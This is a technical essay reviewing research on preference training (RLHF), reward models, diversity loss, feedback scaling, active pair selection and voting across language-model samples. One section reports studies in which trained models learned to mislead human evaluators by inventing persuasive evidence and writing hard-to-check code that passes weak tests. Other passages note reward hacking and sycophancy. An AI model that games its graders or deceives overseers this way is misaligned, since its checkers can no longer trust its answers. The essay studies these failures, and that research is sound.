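People often suggest replacing raters' raw preferences with written criteria. Shapira and colleagues think their results favour supervision based on explicit rules, though they did not test it. OpenAI already had such rules. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI considered compliance with the spec, among other things, when designing rewards. But OpenAI had no test for the sycophancy rule and gave it too little weight, so the rule did not prevent the failure.

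Shen and colleagues found that a model grader was harder to exploit when it could compare an answer with a known correct solution than when it saw only a good answer from the earlier model. This is some evidence for giving graders reference solutions, which are easier to provide for mathematics than for personal advice.

### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose 70% of people prefer joke A to joke B, and the reference model tells each equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this preference into a score difference of 0.85. With β at 0.1, the best policy tells joke A 99.98% of the time, although 30% of people prefer joke B.

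*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this kind of exaggeration happens whenever groups have conflicting preferences, and attributes it to the KL term. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises that a weaker KL penalty worsens the loss of variety. The two findings are compatible. Setting β to 1 in the example would restore the 70:30 split, but it would also hold the policy much closer to the reference model on everything else. The first paper therefore proposes separate weights for variety and for closeness to the reference model.

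Human taste adds to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text. Across 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, they found that raters judged an answer more helpful, on average, if a base model gave it a higher probability. If this bias has weight α in the reward, the best policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β before applying the true reward. If the power were 5, three equally good jokes that the reference model tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time would be told 92%, 7% and 1% of the time.

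Changing the prompt can restore some of the lost variety. Asking for five answers with their probabilities, rather than one answer, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Much of the variety evidently survives training, even though it rarely appears in the model's answers.

Supervised fine-tuning seems less responsible for the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can make a model's output less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews work by Liu that found that variety dropped during the preference stage. After that stage, for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, repeated answers all had the same meaning.

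Preference training reduces the variety of a model's answers. That consistency is welcome when the answer is right, but asking again won't help if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* found that lost variety hurts models on difficult questions that they may attempt several times. Methods that combine many answers from one model also depend on this variety.

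### Answers that convince without being correct

Most worryingly, training may teach a model to hide its errors from the people checking it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave 35 evaluators three minutes for each question about a long story, and gave ten computing students ten minutes to evaluate each program.

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, while correctness barely changed. They also accepted more wrong answers:

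| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On story questions, the model trained for approval invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. A model trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less.

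*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that the policy couldn't determine the right answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward models didn't see the stories at all. Under these conditions, neither the policy nor the reward models could learn to prefer correct answers, but the policy could still learn to sound convincing. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts.

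The critics reran the experiment that used the general preference model, this time with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the exploitation disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the exploitation did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn, but it can't fully explain the exploitation.

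Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human evaluators often have limited information too. That is true of some real tasks, but their paper did not mention the missing text. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two settings. The original experiment still shows that people are easier to fool after a model trains on a reward that can't detect errors. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

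### Is the reward model "just a vibe check"?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used that phrase in August 2024 in a comment that Willison (2024) quoted. Karpathy argued that a reward model measures what looks good to human raters rather than whether a problem has been solved, and that developers can't run RLHF for long before the policy learns to exploit it. The overoptimisation curves support his point about long runs, and the GPT-4o update illustrates the difference between pleasing people and helping them.

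But human approval is often related to quality. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage produced most of its gain in truthfulness, even though labelers judged answers by eye. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts. The clearest counterexample is the corrected story experiment, in which a reward model trained on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once it was given the evidence.

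Karpathy preferred rewards that reflect actual success, and said that nobody had convincingly shown this kind of training for language models at scale in an open domain. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has since become standard for mathematics and code. Shen and colleagues found that automatic checks were harder to exploit than any of their model graders. They also reported that coding improved steadily while overall scores declined, though their paper is inconsistent about whether mathematics also kept improving.

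A reward that can be checked automatically can still be a poor measure of quality. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward check ran only the two simplest tests, and the policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests without solving the problem. Karpathy himself asked how anyone could objectively score a summary or a joke. The objection to training for approval is much weaker for jokes, because people's reactions are close to being the goal. It is strongest for medical, legal or technical advice, where a rater may like an answer long before anyone can find out whether it was right.

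## How quality grows with the amount of feedback

On the elicitation account, the first few thousand comparisons should produce most of the improvement, and experiments largely support this. Quality usually keeps rising with more feedback, but each batch adds less than the one before.

"More feedback" can mean more comparisons for training the reward model, more prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, or more answers sampled for each prompt. The last two require more computation rather than more human time.

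### Prompts, samples and model size

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models to see which of these inputs are worth increasing. They mostly used GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained their reward models on both preference pairs and answers marked right or wrong, and most of their tests measured reasoning. The table shows the policy's average score after PPO training on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

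| Training | 9-billion-parameter reward model | 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 answers per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 answers per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Sampling four times as many answers added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from one to four produced the biggest improvements. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers, sampling 16 answers made the model noticeably worse.

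In a run with more than 200,000 prompts, scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then flattened, so later prompts improved them little, although the reward kept rising.

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, which is a little misleading, since the large policy still improved and probably had less room to do so. They suspect that errors in the reward model limit RLHF.

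The training data for the reward model was the exception. The researchers used up to 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of marked solutions to each. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. The reward model's ability to pick good answers improved almost linearly as the share of questions used rose from an eighth to all of them. The experiment covered only one subject, with checkable answers, but it suggests that a reward model can keep improving with new prompts long after the policy has stopped benefiting from them.

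Experiments at ByteDance by Shen and colleagues show that the choice of prompts can matter more than the number. Adding 5 million prompts brought no improvement, so they kept only the 10% with the lowest reward scores, about half a million, reasoning that these were harder and less open to exploitation. They also trained first on programming and mathematics, where the checks are most reliable.

Together these changes raised the overall score on the original test set by 1.1 points for both the 25-billion-parameter and 150-billion-parameter models. On a harder test set, the gains were 1.2 and 1.4 points, respectively. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Most of the larger model's gain on the harder test set came from the prompt selection. But when Shen and colleagues selected 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, performance fell, and they concluded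 that good training prompts are scarce.

### The square root of a logarithm

Neither of these studies measured how the result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues did, and they also derived a formula for it. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

The formula is based on picking the best of many random draws. If you choose 10 people at random, the tallest will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean height. The tallest of 100 will be 2.5 above it, the tallest of 1,000 will be 3.2 and the tallest of 10,000 will be 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds less, because very tall people are rare and you have probably already picked someone nearly as tall. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean.

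Aouad and colleagues treat answers in the same way. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction *p* of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. The policy starts out knowing nothing about quality, so its answers are average. They prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

The proof sets two separate limits, one of which comes from the KL divergence. If a policy has KL divergence *K* from a policy that is independent of quality, a standard inequality limits its gain to *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for any positive number *t*. This limit is tightest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

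The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is average. The policy therefore can't do better than choose the best of about 2*pM* draws.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to this bound. They take √(2*M*) answers and compare every pair, which uses the *M* comparisons and ranks all the answers. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. Because ln √(2*M*) is half of ln 2*M*, the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of only about √2 when *M* is large. The gain grows with *M* in the same way when labels are noisy, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

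The formula implies very slow growth. If we ignore *p*, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles ln *M* from 6.9 to 13.8, so the predicted gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the predicted gain by 5% when starting from 1,000 and by 2.5% when starting from 1,000,000.

Prompt overlap makes the early growth faster. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, 1,000 comparisons are worth about as much as 10 on that prompt, and 1,000,000 are worth about 10,000. The logarithm of this effective number quadruples and the predicted gain doubles, which is still a small improvement for a thousand times as many labels.

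Quality also depends on *K* in the formula, the distance the developer allows the policy to move. Extra comparisons don't improve quality if that distance is short, nor does extra optimisation if there are few comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They gathered answers to 1,000 prompts from users of a chatbot comparison site, and the large model labeled 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each smaller model for best-of-*n* sampling on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true score at any *n* up to 8,192.

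They then fitted four curves to the results from ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters each. *R*² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

| Gain grows in proportion to | *R*² |
|---|---|
| √ln *M* | 0.992 |
| ln *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence against linear growth, and even against growth with the square root of *M*, but it barely distinguishes √ln *M* from ln *M*. √ln *M* fitted significantly better for reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels, ln *M* fitted the smallest models slightly better. They didn't test a weak power law such as *M*^0.1, which would look much the same over this range.

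The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of labels. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the growth must come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. The researchers didn't train a policy or ask people to compare answers, and left both to future work.

### Choosing comparisons during training

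The formula assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality. A Google DeepMind team dropped that assumption in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They reported that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on fewer than 20,000 choices matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

The ordinary, "offline" version first collects all the comparisons, using answers from the starting model, then trains a reward model and finally the policy. The new version updates both models as the choices come in. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 answers, and the system picks two of them to compare. After receiving the 64 choices, it adjusts the reward model slightly, then the policy, and moves on to the next 64 prompts. The comparisons therefore use answers from the current policy rather than the starting model.

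With earlier online methods, performance tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this with what it calls an affirmative nudge. The policy learns from a signal equal to the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. If that probability is 70%, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive constant to both. If the constant were 0.05, a value made up for this example, the signals would become +0.25 and −0.15, so training would reinforce good answers more strongly than it suppresses bad ones. The paper doesn't explain why this works. One plausible reason is that suppressing an answer doesn't specify what the policy should write instead. Lowering the learning rate, or going back to a version from before the collapse, also avoided the problem but gave worse results.

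The other main change is how the system picks the two answers. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. The team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, and each separately predicts which answer a person would prefer. The system picks the pair on which these predictions vary most.

Disagreement among the networks is different from uncertainty they all share. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance for each answer, they agree, and there is little to learn from the choice. If half of them give one answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, a single choice will show many of them to be wrong. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

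Asghari and colleagues found that online updates alone beat the offline method, and that choosing pairs by disagreement added another large gain. They also tried updating the policy directly from choices, without a reward model, but couldn't make this competitive.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The team simulated all the human choices with a reward model that was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same reward model determined the win rates, so a policy that learned its quirks would have scored well. The team also developed the offline baseline itself and deliberately left out details that others would need to reproduce the results.

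The paper's most striking figure is a thousandfold gain, in which a million choices with the new method would match a billion offline. This is an extrapolation. The team had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, and fitted each method's win rate with the curve

*w*(*n*) = 1 − 0.5 · (*n*/*a*)^(−*b*),

where *n* is the number of choices, and *a* and *b* are constants for each method. The projection extends the new method's curve to five times the available data and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

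The thousandfold figure is also consistent with diminishing returns. Under this formula, each doubling of the data reduces the share of lost comparisons by a fixed percentage. For illustration, halving that share would take 32 times as many choices if *b* were 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if *b* were 0.1. The reported figures (10 times the efficiency at 20,000 choices and 1,000 times at a million) imply that *b* is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline method, so the new method's advantage grows because the offline method's returns diminish faster.

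### Why the two results are compatible

These findings can be consistent with Aouad and colleagues' formula because, when returns are logarithmic, it can take an enormous number of additional labels to produce even a modest gain in quality.

Choosing pairs as the results come in can greatly reduce the number of comparisons people have to label. Suppose we want to find the best of 1,000,001 answers to a single prompt, and every comparison is accurate. A knockout tournament, where the winners of each round meet in the next, takes 1,000,000 comparisons. If we have to fix all the pairs in advance, we need to compare every possible pair, because any two answers might turn out to be the best two. That takes about 500 billion comparisons, or 500,000 times as many.

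The gain in quality is far smaller. With 1,000,000 comparisons fixed in advance, the all-pairs design in Aouad and colleagues' proof finds the best of 1,414 answers, about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. The tournament's winner is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. That is nearly 50% more from the same number of comparisons, but the tournament's gain still grows only as √ln *M*.

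The experiments also differed in where their answers came from. Aouad and colleagues took all of their answers from one fixed model. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy supplied new answers as it improved, so later comparisons started with better answers. The formula covers neither answers from an improving policy nor adaptively chosen pairs, and Aouad and colleagues list adaptive collection as an open question.

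Other tests of choosing pairs have had mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in online DPO, using four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each update cycle took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, random pairs sometimes made its general ability collapse, with average losses of 10 to 12 benchmark points under two of the judges, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

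This doesn't contradict the benefit of fresh answers, because the random baseline had them too. Oh and colleagues also tested a different rule, which chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. It didn't use an ensemble to measure disagreement.

Selecting pairs with a large predicted gap in quality did help in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models and used a language model as the judge. It worked better than selecting the most uncertain pairs, and it matched or beat existing ways of building such datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The best rule may differ between experiments because 30 models of very different sizes produce many pairs with a clear winner, whereas 16 answers from one policy may produce few.

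Annotation contracts make these methods harder to use. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that developers often assemble their comparisons in advance and send them to labelers in a batch. Updating after every 64 choices would take more than 300 rounds for 20,000 choices, with labelers ready to answer each time. A vendor that delivers once a week can't work this way, but it could still support a few larger rounds like Anthropic's.

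### Label quality against quantity

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones. If labelers make mistakes at random, a careful yes-or-no label that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information, and a quick one that is wrong 30% of the time carries about 0.12. The careful label carries about 4.5 times as much information, so it is the better purchase unless it costs more than 4.5 times as much.

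*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows, in a simulation with a known reward, that a reward model leads to worse choices when more of the comparisons in its dataset are ambiguous. The researchers kept the dataset the same size and made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous, meaning that the better option won only 40% to 60% of the time.

Random noise matters most when labels are scarce. For a developer with 100,000 labels, having 4.5 times as many raises the predicted gain by only about 6% on Aouad and colleagues' curve. The curve also kept its general shape when a third of the labels were flipped.

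Mistakes that labellers share, such as a preference for flattering answers, are more serious than random ones because extra labels don't average them out. OpenAI's two summarising projects, which used similar numbers of labels, suggest that how developers collect labels can matter more than the number of labels.

Developers can also remove bad labels after collecting them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several open preference datasets with an independent reward model and found pairs in which the "preferred" answer scored lower than the rejected one. Its filter keeps pairs that have good prompts and labels that match the reward model's scores. This removes some errors, but if the reward model were biased toward long answers, the filter would also remove labels that correctly favoured short ones.

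Preference pairs chosen because they look most useful can still have wrong labels. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares two measures by using each to select the top 10% of a dataset, then having GPT-4 judge a sample of the selected pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the existing labels more often for one selection than for the other.

### Returns to reinforcement learning compute

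Training on problems with checkable answers needs no human comparisons, so a shortage of labels can't limit it in the same way, but its returns still seem to diminish. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much training compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute (the computation a model uses when it answers).

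Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) summarises Ord's calculation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score by about half as much, and Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

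Small errors in reading the charts change the result substantially. A straight line from exactly 33% to 66% would give a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts contain few points. It agrees that Ord's comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 fit the same pattern, but thinks better algorithms have probably made the training curve steeper since then. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

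*How well does RL scale* (2025), the essay version of Ord's argument, links the poor returns to how little information a model gets from each reinforcement learning attempt. A commenter named Jacob replied that if training were inefficient by a constant factor, the whole curve would move to the right but its slope wouldn't change. The slope would become shallower only if training became less efficient as it went on.

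Longer answers would reduce the slope. Ord noted that DeepSeek R1's answers grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would by itself halve the slope.

Another commenter objected that Ord's comparison leaves out the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to solve problems that the earlier model couldn't solve with any realistic amount of inference. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning productive. He thinks most of the benefit comes from that longer reasoning, so users pay for it every time. Epoch AI largely agrees about the source of the gains, but estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly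 5 to 10 a year.

Jacob also expected the slope to improve as developers spend more on training problems. Developers initially used so little compute for reinforcement learning that running more training on the same problems was cheaper than creating new ones. But a model that trains too long on a narrow set of problems learns less and less that carries over to other tests. As compute becomes the larger expense, new problems become a better use of money.

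## Voting and choosing among independent answers

Developers can also use extra computation to produce several answers to the same question and choose one. In the simplest combinations, each model answers without access to the others' answers. The usual argument for voting on such answers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 how a jury's reliability depends on its size.

Suppose *n* voters (an odd number) each choose between two options, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

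Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. For three voters, this simplifies to *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters reach 64.8%, 11 reach 75.3% and 101 reach about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, juries of the same sizes reach only 35.2%, 24.7% and about 2%.

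Returns diminish even in the favourable case. The second and third voters add 2.4 points each, the next eight add 1.3 each, and the next 90 add 0.25 each.

Voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers get 10% each, a large vote almost always picks the right one, but if one wrong answer gets 35%, the vote almost always picks that instead.

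A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 40% of the time on the other half, an average of 60%. With enough samples, a majority vote gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so accuracy falls to 50%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, the error rate of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share on which it is equally likely to be either.

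### Sampling one model many times

Self-consistency takes a vote among repeated answers from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models worked examples, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and kept the most common final answer. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to its reasoning didn't help, because those probabilities were about equal. The baseline was a single answer, so voting meant generating about 40 times as much text.

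The "agents" in *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are mostly repeated samples of one model too. Voting among 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 35% to 59%, beating the 54% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored with a single answer. But 40 answers from the small model take roughly seven times as much computation as one from the large model, and voting raised the large model's accuracy to 74%. The small model had already reached about 54% with 15 samples, so the first 14 extra samples added about 19 points and the last 25 only about five.

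Newer models make fewer errors on these older tests, so voting has fewer to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers such gains hard to justify when they require 15 to 20 times as many tokens. But Pro's gain removed four-fifths of its errors, which could be worth the money where mistakes are expensive. The study was small, and it used a second model to choose the final answer instead of counting votes.

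*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same pattern on a law school admission test. Leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of 1,037 practice questions. When they were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none of its correct ones wrong. Small models' answers varied between samples far more often, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points.

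### Producing a right answer and recognising it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt (also called pass@*k*). They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each software problem in SWE-bench Lite. Coverage rose logarithmically from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about five points per doubling. At the time, the best single-attempt system solved 43%.

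This method also solved more problems for less money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the problems. One attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. However, the benchmark's tests identified the successful attempts, and someone fixing a new bug may have no test to show whether a fix is correct.

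Without such a test, more samples helped much less. On MATH problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer by voting or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers. Coverage can only rise with more samples, so the gap widens when that accuracy stops improving. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the gap grew from 22 points with eight samples to 31 with 16.

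Better selection can't bring accuracy to 100%, because for some problems none of the model's answers are right. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gave a small coding model up to 500 attempts per task and used model-written tests to choose among its programs. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks still had no correct program. On the rest, the tests often couldn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

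In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured both problems on 150 competition mathematics questions. They drew 16 answers per question from each of three open reasoning models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one answer was right 87.7% of the time. So when the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer only 43% of the time.

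Ma and Zhang then asked each model for eight more attempts and replaced the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Eight more attempts at ordinary reasoning seldom changed the answer. Eight attempts at writing a program to compute it helped more. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the code caused the improvement, but the comparison suggests that switching to a different method may help more than taking more samples with the same one.

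### When a model repeats its mistakes

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examined how voting affects individual questions, using 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

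Both results can hold because a large vote pushes accuracy on each question towards 100% or 0%. Accuracy may fall by 20 points on a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, and rise by 50 points on one that it gets right 50% of the time. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses. Neither the agreement among samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty was a useful guide for limiting voting to the questions where it helps.

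Training a model to reason before it answers can make its errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their parameters. Two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same MATH-500 problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Turning reasoning on raised the rate in all ten comparisons across five tests and two model sizes.

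Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Overall, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various measures of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, but none reliably beat a simple count.

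An alternative to sampling many answers is to give one model more time to think. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, the better choice with a lot of compute is the method whose error rate levels off lower. If voting levels off at 10% errors and longer thinking at 8%, longer thinking eventually makes fewer errors, even if voting is better with little compute.

### Different models, similar mistakes

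Using several models should help if they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On another set of questions with 349 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

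Models made the same errors more often when they came from the same company or had a similar size or architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company, size and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. One wrong option may be tempting, and a mistake in the answer key makes models that answer correctly appear to share an error. Brown and colleagues traced one apparent failure on GSM8K to such a mistake. Using random guessing as the baseline for agreement therefore overstates how much shared errors reflect similar training. Voting is less accurate when models favor the same wrong option, whether the cause is the question or their training.

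Shared failures limit a jury's accuracy. For example, suppose every voter fails on the same 10% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right two-thirds of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall.

| Voters | Independent errors | All fail on the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| 101 | about 98% | 90.0% |

Small juries do slightly better with the shared failures, because their members are more reliable on the remaining questions. Large juries can't exceed 90%. A trial with three or 11 models might therefore not reveal the limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a vote among equally correlated models generally approaches a fixed error rate above zero as models are added.

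Adding weaker models can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On a typical question, 87% of the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer.

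Ma and Zhang tested all six ways of using one of their models to correct another's vote. Each combination used 16 answers from one model and eight from the other. None reliably beat the more accurate model alone, even when that model used only eight answers, a third of the combination's total.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that taking the most common answer from a panel of separately trained models can outperform a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The result depends on the models making sufficiently different errors.

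### The shared failure rate

If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. The shared failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this to any router, vote or cascade that returns one of its members' answers. Such a system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, so it can beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

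Chen measured β in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tests used smaller groups.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Every model wrong (β) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |
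| The same source, free response | 18 | 79 | not comparable | 12.7% | 87.3% |

Removing the answer options from the 79 science questions raised the number that every model got wrong from zero to ten. On the questions and models common to both versions, the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Luck partly explains why at least one model was right on each multiple-choice question. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99% of the time, but there would be no way to tell which.

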